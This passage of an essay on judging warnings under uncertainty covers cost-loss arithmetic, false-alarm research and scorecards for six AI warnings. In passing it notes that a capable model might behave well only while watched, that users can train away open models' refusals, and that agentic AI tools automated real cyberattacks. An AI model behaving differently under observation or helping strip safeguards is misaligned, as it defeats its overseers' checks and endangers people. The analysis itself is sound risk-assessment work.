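|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff was not trading | He needed more than a third of all the index calls | Ask DTC and the other parties to his trades | Their records match his statements |
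| Wirecard had invented profits | Partners that reporters could not find in business | Ask the banks for the balance | The banks confirm the €1.9 billion |
| Herbalife would collapse as a pyramid scheme | Most members earned little | Track sales to outside customers | None that both sides accepted |
| The Y2K collapse was covered up | None | Ask anyone whether their power and bank still worked | None that the believers accepted |

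Markopolos pointed to a specific discrepancy and described a test that people outside Madoff's firm could run quickly. According to Varma, Markopolos's 2005 submission asked the SEC to confirm the options trades with the banks that were supposedly on the other side. If the banks had confirmed the trades, that would have refuted the Ponzi accusation.

An accuser who offers all this can still be wrong, as Markopolos said. But the accusation deserves a proper check, and how much anyone should believe it depends on the result. Without any of this, an accusation may still be true, but an investigator won't know where to start.

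### The Ponzi spokesman

Madoff's clients trusted him for the simpler reason that he had always paid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, examined this reasoning in his 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated points out that everyone who invested with a man named Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years. He tells the audience to trust this record over elaborate theories about Bankman's motives and finances.

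A character called the Epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the next payout. To predict future payouts from past ones, the spokesman has to assume that whatever produced the past ones will continue. An honest investor would have paid those clients, but so would a swindler who wanted to attract larger sums. The record fits both, so the spokesman is assuming the honesty he is supposed to show.

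The spokesman then asks whether the scheme will certainly fail within two years. The Epistemologist can't promise that, so the spokesman calls the accusation unfalsifiable and boasts that his own forecast is bold and clear. The Epistemologist replies that the claim that a coin will always land heads is much easier to disprove than the claim that it is fair, but that is no reason to believe that a coin found in the street always lands heads.

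Yudkowsky's dialogue is really aimed at the argument that AI must be safe because it has not destroyed anyone yet. A capable enough model might behave well only because it is being watched. One reader who reviewed the dialogue could not find anyone who seriously argued as its spokesman does. Another replied that people do so whenever they end a discussion by calling a risk "hypothetical". Madoff came close to the spokesman's argument when he answered investors' doubts by citing his past inspections.

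Other readers objected that the spokesman is a poor empiricist, because a good one would look at more than one company's payouts. Many people have promised high, steady returns, and a large share of them were crooks. This objection refutes the spokesman with ordinary evidence, but it depends on judging Bankman by those people's records rather than his own, and the payouts alone can't settle which to use.

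The payouts are some evidence that the fund is honest, because Ponzi schemes tend to run out of money. Suppose such a scheme has a 15% chance of collapsing each year, while an honest fund has almost none. Ten years of full payouts are then about five times as likely from an honest fund as from a fraud. But steady returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to earn. If 20 frauds offer them for every honest fund that does, ten years of full payouts raise the chance that this fund is honest from about 5% to only 20%. For stronger evidence, an investor can ask whoever is supposed to hold the assets whether they have them.

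## Decide what to do while the verdict is open

Most warnings take far longer to check than a fund's bank balance, so people have to act before they know whether the warning is right. They can decide what to do from a rough probability of harm, the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put prices on Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run up the hill, answering a shout costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a true alarm costs $600. Call the chance of a wolf p. Staying at home then costs the village $600 × p on average, while running up the hill costs $60 whether or not there is a wolf. Running is cheaper when p is above 60/600, or 10%. In general:

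take the precaution if probability of harm > cost of precaution / loss it prevents

The fraction on the right is the cost-loss ratio. At a ratio of 1 to 10, the villagers break even if nine alarms in ten are false, but in the fable they gave up after two or three false alarms. At a ratio of 1 to 100, they break even with 99 false alarms for each real one, because the losses from 100 trips up the hill equal the loss from the one disaster they prevent. That is the upper limit for a well-judged alarm system, which will usually have fewer false alarms because someone who shouts whenever the chance is at least 1% will sometimes shout when it is much higher.

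Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, uses this arithmetic in an essay on how often an ideal person would cry wolf. She thinks people have become afraid of raising even one alarm that comes to nothing. Several people had asked her whether anyone in AI safety had cried wolf about an early GPT model. She was tempted to say no, but she thought that would concede that a single unfulfilled warning is shameful. If everyone saves their credibility for one undeniable danger, nobody will mention the 5% risks that are worth a precaution. Grace admits that this argument gives alarmists an excuse for any number of false alarms, so she proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them.

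### The shepherd and the neighbours

A reader of Grace's essay replied that the shepherd and his neighbours may have different ratios. The shepherd's might be 1 to 100 and his neighbours' 1 to 10. The twentieth false alarm could then be worth raising for the shepherd but not worth answering for his neighbours, who would not come for the twenty-first even if the wolf was real.

Suppose that shouting costs the shepherd $6 worth of trouble, and climbing the hill costs the neighbours $60 between them. A wolf would kill $600 worth of his sheep and $600 worth of theirs. When the chance of a wolf is 5%, each side expects to lose $30 if nobody acts. That is more than the shepherd's $6, so he wants to shout, but less than the neighbours' $60, so they should stay at home.

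The neighbours' problem gets worse if every shout sounds the same. Suppose the shepherd shouts 100 times, 90 times when the chance of a wolf is 2% and 10 times when it is 50%. On average, 6.8 wolves will come, 5 of them on the ten occasions when the chance was 50%.

| What the neighbours do | Cost of climbing | Value of their sheep saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every shout | $0 | $0 | $0 |
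| Answer every shout | $6,000 | $4,080 | −$1,920 |
| Answer only the ten serious ones | $600 | $3,000 | +$2,400 |

If the neighbours can't tell the shouts apart, they do best to ignore them all, including ten they would have wanted to answer. The shepherd could solve this by shouting "probably nothing" or "even chance" instead of "wolf".

At some probabilities, the neighbours are also right to stay at home even though the village as a whole loses by it. At a chance of 8%, the neighbours expect to lose $48 if they stay, which is less than the $60 it costs them to climb. But the shepherd expects to lose $48 as well, and the combined $96 is more than the $66 it costs to shout and climb. If the shepherd paid the neighbours $20 to come, everyone would be better off. Without some arrangement like this, people will ask for too much precaution when they pay nothing for it and agree to too little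 when they would suffer none of the loss.

### When the simple rule misleads

The villagers' 10% threshold assumes that they always save the sheep. If they arrive in time on only half their trips, each trip prevents half as much loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 20%. However terrible the harm, a precaution that hardly works needs a much higher probability of harm to justify it than a reliable one does.

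The rule also minimises the average cost over many occasions, which is of little use to a village that has only one flock to lose. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, worked through a 30-day month with one dangerous day on average and a cost-loss ratio of 1 in 10. An imperfect warning system should raise a false alarm on 8% of the safe days, or about two a month, to minimise the average cost, but on 23%, or about seven a month, to limit the damage in an unusually bad month. Someone who could not recover from a large loss should therefore accept more false alarms than the rule allows.

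Small precautions can add up to a large cost. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. At the time, forecasters warned whole counties, and warning only a smaller area around the storm reduces that cost. Precautions against unrelated dangers add up too. A family that spends a thousandth of its income guarding against each of 500 unlikely disasters has spent half its income, even if each precaution passed the test by itself. It should start with the precautions that prevent the most expected loss per dollar.

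### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm does more harm than a wasted trip if it makes people less likely to respond to the next warning. Roulston and Smith built this into their calculation. In the simplest version, the share of people who obey equals the probability at which forecasters start to warn, so only 10% obey if forecasters warn at 10%. When precautions are cheap, the best threshold is then about 58%, which would prevent about 38% of the losses, compared with about 10% for a threshold of 10%. Britain's Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looked far too high by the ordinary cost-loss rule but is close to this result.

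That version assumes that forecasts of 90% are as common as forecasts of 10%, which isn't true for rare disasters. When Roulston and Smith made confident forecasts rare and listeners very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the expected cost by less than 5%. They preferred giving people the probability and letting them apply their own cost-loss ratios.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment comparing the two approaches, with details in LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played the manager of a road company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile above a 20% chance of frost. A computer advised most of the students to salt when the chance of frost reached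 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group, and the share of its alarms that were false ranged from 68% to 53%. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of frost.

The 354 students whose results counted did worst when the computer gave the most false alarms. But raising its threshold from 20% to 30% made no reliable difference to trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability helped. Among students whose computer used the correct 20% threshold, the expected cost per night fell from $1,050 to $991, and they followed the advice more often. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, though this could have been due to chance.

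These gains are modest. Perfect decisions would have cost $920 a night and salting every night $1,000, so students who received only advice did worse than if they had salted every time. The experiment also did not test warnings that are false 99 times in 100.

Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018) found a larger effect in a game of 100 rounds. Players could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens, and the risk changed each round. When protection cost 75 tokens, most players normally took the risk. In rounds dangerous enough to justify paying, they chose correctly 62% of the time when they received only a recommendation and 88% of the time when they saw the probability. Each earlier false alarm made players less willing to pay when they should, especially with bare recommendations. Explaining how the recommendation worked was less effective than showing the probability.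 Players did slightly better with bare recommendations when the right choice was the one they would normally make.

Students in laboratory experiments risk only a few dollars, so people may behave differently when the danger is real. The field evidence is less consistent than the laboratory evidence.

| Study | Evidence | Where false alarms were more common | Where people thought them more common |
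|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* | US tornado casualties, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries | Not studied |
| Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* | 804 Americans, soon after real warnings | Less protective action | No clear effect |
| Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?* | About 4,160 people in the south-eastern US | No clear effect | More protective action |
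| Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* | 419 people in Chiba, Japan, after a heavy-rain warning | Not studied | No clear effect |
| Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* | 997 people in Kyushu, Japan | No link to what people thought | Less evacuation |

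Simmons and Sutter estimated that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. They allowed for other differences between tornadoes but did not observe whether anyone took shelter. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done and found that fewer had acted in counties with more false alarms, which supports the cry-wolf explanation.

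People seem not to know how often their local warnings are false. Nearly 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The people Lim and colleagues surveyed guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. If residents don't notice false alarms, it is hard to see how false alarms could be reducing their trust. Residents may react to false alarms without being able to estimate how common they are, or those counties may differ in some other way that nobody measured.

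People who perceived more false alarms took *more* precautions, but this finding is also hard to interpret. The precautions may have caused the perception, because people who shelter at every warning have more reason to remember the false ones. Lim and colleagues also found that relief increased more than any other emotion when a tornado warning proved false, and 58% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time. People may respond differently to a real warning than they say they would to a hypothetical one.

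False alarms probably reduce response somewhat, but most studies find a much smaller effect than in the fable, where nobody comes at all. The closest real case may be a siren in Carnation, Washington, meant to warn residents that the dam upstream has failed. It gave eight false alarms in four years, and one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. The siren can only be on or off, so she can't tell from it whether the chance that the dam has failed is 1% or 100%, and waiting a few minutes could be fatal if it had.

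Reducing false alarms also has a drawback. American forecasters have raised the threshold for a tornado warning, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that having fewer false alarms had merit, but he had earlier estimated that the two effects on casualties were about equal, so the change may have saved few lives overall.

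### How to word a warning

In June 2026 Wellington declared a local emergency and ordered people to leave some coastal homes because of a forecast of powerful swells. Hundreds left, there was little damage, and commentators asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings*, point out that the forecast of huge waves was right, since one buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. Scientists had been much less sure what the waves would do on shore, which depended on the tide and the shape of the coast and seabed. A warning that gave separate probabilities for huge waves and for damage on shore would have been easier to judge afterwards.

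The engineer who was worried about a dam could write:

"Without repairs, I think there is a 5% chance that this dam will fail by the end of 2030. I recommend fitting a gauge to the crack now, which would cost $200,000. I will review this in June 2028. If the crack has grown by less than 1 cm, I will lower my estimate to 1%. If it has grown by more than 3 cm, I will recommend reinforcing the dam."

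This gives the owners a probability to compare with their own costs, a date to ask questions, and a result that would show that the engineer was too worried. It also protects the engineer, because a few years without the predicted event are only weak evidence against a 5% warning.

A small probability given by itself can make people too relaxed. In an earlier version of the road experiment, students who saw a probability of about 17% to 23% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was worthwhile. Adding a recommendation helps. In Bolton and Katok's game, giving both did almost as well in each situation as whichever of the two worked better alone. Comparing the risk with its normal level may also help, as when the Japanese authorities said 1% instead of the usual 0.1%, but LeClerc cautions that such comparisons can frighten people into precautions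 that aren't worth taking.

After the danger has passed, the person who warned should explain what happened and what they would do differently. Such openness can reduce scepticism, according to a briefing note by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023). Eaves and colleagues want public reviews after each emergency, and want residents and iwi (Māori tribal groups) to help set the thresholds for action beforehand. That would let the people who would have to evacuate say how many false alarms they are willing to accept.

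### How to respond to one

The dam's owners should start from their own costs. Suppose reinforcement would cost $10 million and prevent a collapse that would cost $100 million. Reinforcement is worth the money only if the chance of collapse exceeds 10%. The engineer puts it at 5%, so the owners should not reinforce yet, but other precautions may still be justified.

If the gauge would reveal a dangerous crack in time, the owners would pay $200,000 now and have a 5% chance of paying $10 million later, for an expected cost of $700,000. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $5 million, and reinforcing immediately costs $10 million. Even a gauge that caught only half of dangerous cracks would lower the expected cost to about $3 million.

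Cheap, reversible steps give people time to learn more, as making and storing the swine flu vaccine might have in 1976. This works only if some sign of the danger appears before the harm occurs. A gauge on a cracked dam is useless if the dam could burst without the crack growing first. The owners would then have to choose between reinforcing the dam and accepting the risk. In the meantime, they could lower the water level and let it rise again if the danger proved small.

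Before they see any results, the owners should also write down when they will look again and what they will do. Otherwise they may take two quiet years as proof that the engineer was wrong, or keep paying for precautions because nobody remembers why they began. In June 2028 they can compare the crack with the two measurements in the warning. If it has grown by 2 cm, which neither side planned for, they should ask the engineer for a new probability and a new date, and keep the old ones on record.

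## Apply the procedure to warnings about misuse, jobs and elections

Few people have kept a record of old warnings about AI, so critics and defenders disagree even about whether those warnings have failed. In March 2026 the essayist Casey Mock wrote that the predictions of "the doomer community", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had been wrong "nearly without exception". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the passage with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. But in early 2025 a defender of this community had looked for specific forecasts of an AI catastrophe that had proved false and found none from anyone prominent.

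The defender's search was not thorough. It relied on wide reading and a request for examples on Twitter, which fewer than 10,000 people saw, many of them already sympathetic. The clearest example it found was from StopAI, a protest group that had reportedly claimed that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power could cause extinction. Such models were already in public use at the time.

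Mock and Marcus don't list failed catastrophe forecasts either. Mock complains that "the imagined trajectory keeps failing to materialize". In a longer extract that BB (2026) reposted in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda*, Mock mainly argues that years of talk about AI as the hinge of history made the Pentagon want to control it. Marcus mostly counts forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most mental work, is only two or three years away. Such a forecast fails if AGI is late, whether or not the forecaster predicted any harm. Marcus drafted his objections to those dates in the summer of 2025, so many of the forecasts he had in mind do not come due until 2027 or 2028.

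In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) counts almost anything a technology executive has got wrong as crying wolf, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's promise that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These are fair examples of executives exaggerating, but they are promises about products and are little evidence about warnings of harm. Jones also mocks an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within about ten years, which nobody could have scored by October 2026.

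### Six entries

A fairer count starts from what people said at the time. The earliest of the six warnings here, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was about misuse of its language model GPT-2. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), thousands of people asked AI companies to stop training stronger models for a while. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned the US Senate about biological weapons in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). The World Economic Forum warned about false information and elections in its *Global Risks Report 2024*. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast more cyberattacks in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. Amodei gave the last warning, about office jobs, to the news site Axios in May 2025.

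| Warning | Harm described | Probability | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Misleading news, impersonation, fake posts, spam and phishing | Not stated | Not stated | People can use the full model |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Profound risks to society and humanity" | Not stated | Not stated | Companies keep building stronger models without enough planning |
| Biological weapons, July 2023 | AI able to supply the missing steps for a large attack | "Substantial risk" | Two to three years | No appropriate safeguards |
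| Elections, January 2024 | False information that disrupts elections and undermines new governments | Not stated | Two years | Not stated |
| Cyberattacks, January 2024 | More attacks, with greater impact | "Almost certainly" | Two years | No major breakthrough in AI |
| Office jobs, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone, and unemployment of 10–20% | "Could" | One to five years | Not stated |

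Only the cyberattack warning has anything close to a number, because it uses "almost certain", which British intelligence analysts define as 95% or more. The six warnings are also less independent than they look. Amodei gave two of them and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, so a reader who distrusts his judgement should discount all three.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. At first it published only a small version, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. It called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The Gradient's *OpenAI* attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the media coverage, though critics often attribute it to OpenAI. OpenAI had described ways people might misuse the model, without saying how likely any of them was. Some outsiders were just as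 unsure. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, a post on the fast.ai site the same week, made a case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and looked for misuse. By August 2019 it had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies. In a test by Cornell researchers, 72% of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen which of the model's articles to show them. In November OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat.

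Its best check for misuse was fairly weak. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. Suppose someone used it to search a social network where 1 post in 1,000 came from the model, and it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing. Of 100,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 1 flagged post in 54 would be the model's.

Holding GPT-2 back can explain the lack of visible harm only until November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. Nobody has traced a well-known disinformation campaign to it. A better explanation is that GPT-2 wrote too badly to be much use. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and people needed several tries to get a good sample. OpenAI predicted when it released the full model that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. By January 2024, according to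 the NCSC, generative AI could already write phishing messages without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often give them away.

"Too early" is often a rescue explanation, but here it does well on the first question because OpenAI had written in February 2019 that it expected such concerns to grow over time. The evidence favours bad timing only moderately, because OpenAI never gave a date by which the harm should have appeared.

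### The pause letter

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They phrased their main fears as questions, such as whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They did not predict a catastrophe within six months or any other period.

The companies did not pause, so a pause cannot explain why civilisation survived the six months. Survival was almost as likely if the signatories' fears were justified as if they were not, although some people count it as a failed prediction. Even a signatory who privately gave disaster a 1% chance in those six months should have lost hardly any confidence.

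The signatories' beliefs are also unclear. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged a few days later that not all of them fully agreed with the letter. Marcus signed it three years before he accused others of overselling AI. His positions are consistent, because someone can think current AI is unreliable and still want companies to slow down, but a critic who counts every signature as a prediction of doom would have to count his as one.

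The letter is weak in a different way, because its signatories did not estimate how far six months of work was likely to reduce the risk or what would be lost by the delay. A government would have needed both estimates to decide whether to impose a pause. The signatories wanted developers to show that their systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not describe a result that would have shown the pause to be unnecessary. Because the letter warned of an uncertain risk, it can't be scored as false, and its supporters can't cite it as a successful forecast.

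### Biological weapons

Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help with steps in making biological weapons that people can't learn from textbooks or Google. The models of 2023 could help with some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He said that extending the trend by two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that models could fill in everything that was missing, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

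He was therefore forecasting what AI would be able to do, not when someone would attack. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said several witnesses expected some of the worst biological dangers within two years, or perhaps sooner (The Washington Times, 2023). That two-year deadline passed in July 2025 without the harm. Amodei's deadline passed in July 2026, and judging his forecast means asking whether unprotected models could have supplied the missing steps by then. Amodei did encourage a stronger reading by also speaking of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within the same period.

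Some evidence suggests that the capability arrived on time. In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a novice make such weapons. This doesn't show that the model could do it, and Anthropic was judging its own product. In 2023 Amodei had given the public only a coarse summary of the evidence and offered senators more detail in private. That may have been wise, since a full account could help an attacker, but it means outsiders have to rely on his word.

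By December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a large biological attack carried out with AI's help. The four tests for prevention give mixed results on whether safeguards prevented one.

- **Scale and timing.** Anthropic had already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests by the time of the testimony, and had built systems to identify users who broke its rules. It strengthened these protections before the three years were up.
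- **Mechanism.** Refusals block the particular help that Amodei was worried about. They do nothing to stop someone who already has the knowledge.
- **Findings beforehand.** The 2023 study found models that were only beginning to be dangerous, so the early safeguards probably had little to prevent.
- **Those who did little.** Amodei warned that attackers could steal a model, build their own or adapt an open one. People who download an open model can train away its refusals, yet no known attack has come from that direction either.

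The last test is the most informative, as it was for Y2K. If safeguards at a few companies were all that prevented an attack, we would expect attackers to have used models without safeguards. But open models have generally been somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, and an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and a desire to kill many people. Very few people have all three, so there may have been no attack to prevent.

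The absence of large attacks hardly helps us choose between these explanations. Suppose the chance of a large attack is 3% a year if AI help is freely available and 1% if good safeguards are in place. A year without an attack is then 97% likely if the safeguards fail and 99% likely if they work, a likelihood ratio of only 1.02.

A company can show that its model refuses dangerous requests in tests, and it can count the requests it blocks. Neither measures how many attacks it prevented, because most people who ask a forbidden question would never have built a weapon. Better evidence would come from experiments in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a protected model, an unprotected model or only the internet. If novices with the unprotected model did no better than those with only the internet, the safeguards could not have prevented much. If they did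 much better, and novices with the protected model did not, the case that the safeguards prevent attacks would be much stronger, though it would still depend on how many people want to attack.

The evidence weakly favours chance, meaning that a rare event did not happen in a short period. Prevention may have contributed. The forecast about capability looks more right than wrong.

### Elections

Experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the following two years, when close to three billion people were expected to vote. That ranking does not mean they thought the harm was more likely than not. Many commentators made a narrower prediction, that deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI) would mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections.

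The fakes did appear. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Investigators soon identified the political consultant behind it, regulators fined him $6 million, and Biden won the primary easily. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that about half of the cases were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

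For the prediction to come true, the fakes had to be convincing, reach many voters, be believed and then change votes. The fakes were convincing, but no good evidence has emerged that they changed votes in any major election of 2024. This counts against the prediction more than a delay would, because a later step failed to follow an earlier one. The mistake was probably to assume that convincing lies had been scarce. People who want to believe something false about a politician will often accept a crude edit or a false caption, so a more realistic fake adds little.

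Small effects could still have gone unnoticed. A fake that changed 1 vote in 1,000 could decide a very close race without anyone being able to see its effect in the results. The evidence therefore counts moderately against large effects from deepfakes but provides little information about small ones.

A chatbot that argues with voters works differently from a fake recording, so a warning about it needs its own entry and can't count in favor of the warning about deepfakes. Tests like the one at Cornell are weak evidence about either danger, because a reader can find an article credible without changing their vote.

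### Cyberattacks

The NCSC's 2024 forecast was unusually careful. The agency gave a probability and a two-year period, and stated its assumption that there would be no transformative breakthrough in AI. It expected the threat to come from better versions of existing techniques, especially phishing, and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. It also specified the sign to look for: a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks.

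The NCSC's forecast did not specify how large the rise should be, or how to separate AI's share from attacks that would have happened anyway. Read literally, it would have been correct if AI had led to a few extra phishing emails. In its annual review later that year, the NCSC (2024) already described criminals using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. That supports the forecast, but only weakly, because the agency was judging its own prediction and the prediction could hardly have failed.

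In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a much bolder warning that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". For a while the sceptics seemed to be right. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen such a rise in attacks.

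Those quiet months should not have changed many minds. Suppose someone in June was 90% sure that a visible rise would begin within a year, and thought it equally likely to begin in any month. After four quiet months, they should still have been 86% sure that it would begin within that year.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out a series of steps in a break-in by itself. Security teams had built these tools to test their own defences. The best known, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. On 5 December, in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the bureau dated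 such campaigns to at least October and described attacks on critical infrastructure around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI.)

The rise had therefore already begun by 3 November, the date of the report that nobody had seen one. It could go unnoticed without anyone hiding it, because victims take time to discover a break-in and agencies take time to collect victims' reports. A few quiet weeks are especially weak evidence when reports arrive a month or two late.

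*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that a third agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, against federal, state and local government and critical infrastructure. The three agencies' reports are not fully independent, since Britain and the United States share intelligence and the NCSC and the FBI both focus on Artex.

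Some caution is still necessary because, as Skinner notes, the FBI named neither the agencies attacked nor the attackers. A wave of technology failures had also disrupted American services in the preceding weeks, but officials blamed most of them on technical faults. Counting those failures as evidence for the warning would make it look more successful than it was.

The sceptics who doubted that AI would invent new kinds of attack have been right so far. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers no capability a typical criminal lacked, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, though later ones may not be. But the NCSC predicted in 2024 that AI would improve old methods, so these findings don't count against its forecast. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat*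 (2026), the NCSC still expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

Other sceptical claims look weaker now. In his 2025 draft, Marcus wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models acted without human intervention. By autumn 2026, criminals were using them to automate several stages of a break-in, from finding a target to removing its data. But in the 2026 post that included that passage, Marcus also complained that talk of distant dangers distracted people from immediate ones such as cybercrime, and the attacks support him on that point.

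The evidence strongly suggests that the warning of more AI-assisted attacks was right. Whether the 2024 forecast got the timing right is less clear, because its two-year period ended in January 2026, about eight months before the marked rise. In a follow-up assessment, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more people the means to break into computers by 2027, and that appears to have happened early.

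NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) has since given a new warning of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. It should go on the form now, with a deadline of November 2028 and a definition of "attack". The definition matters because the warning will almost certainly come true if an attempted break-in at a water company counts, but may not if the attack has to cut off the water supply.

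### Office jobs

Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Axios called this a "white-collar bloodbath". Jones remembers the phrase as "blue-collar bloodbath", which would be a forecast about different workers, and lists the prediction among those that never came to pass. But its deadline is not until May 2030.

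Amodei's 2025 warning is a new entry on the form, not an old deadline that he has moved, because he gave no date for job losses in his 2023 testimony. He said then only that AI's effects on employment would probably differ in the short, medium and long term.

People can start checking this warning before 2030. If half of entry-level office jobs disappeared at a steady rate over the full five years, about 13% of the remaining jobs would go each year, and about a fifth of the original number would be gone by December 2026. A much smaller fall by then would be evidence against a steady decline, but weaker evidence against a sudden one, because companies may adopt AI slowly at first and then quickly.

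A large fall in junior jobs would not by itself show that AI was the cause, since companies also cut junior posts when the economy is weak or when they move the work abroad. Comparing similar companies that did and did not adopt AI would give better evidence.

Unemployment figures could also miss part of the harm. An office worker who loses a job to AI and then earns less as a shop assistant counts as employed. Anyone checking the warning in 2030 should look at wages as well as jobs, and decide before then which figures would count against the warning.

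### The six verdicts

| Warning | Outcome by December 2026 | Explanation that the evidence favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No known large-scale misuse of GPT-2; later models write convincing phishing messages | Bad timing, because the model was too weak | Moderate |
| Pause letter | No pause, and no dated harm to check | None needed, because it was a warning under uncertainty | Strong |
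| Biological weapons | No publicly known attack; capability probably close to what was forecast | Chance, perhaps with some prevention | Weak |
| Election deepfakes | Fakes appeared, with no good evidence that they changed a major result | Flawed argument about how voters are misled | Moderate |
| Cyberattacks | Marked rise since September 2026, using familiar methods | None needed, because the harm came; reports lagged behind it | Strong for the rise, weak for the 2024 deadline |
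| Office jobs | Still open | None yet, because the deadline is May 2030 | Too early to judge |

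## Apply the procedure to warnings of lost control and extinction

We will eventually be able to check the warning about office jobs against employment figures. The gravest warning about AI, that people will lose control of it and it will kill everyone, can't be confirmed this way because nobody would be left to record the outcome. The procedure still applies, but most of the evidence has to come from events that should happen earlier if the warning is right.

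### What the insiders said

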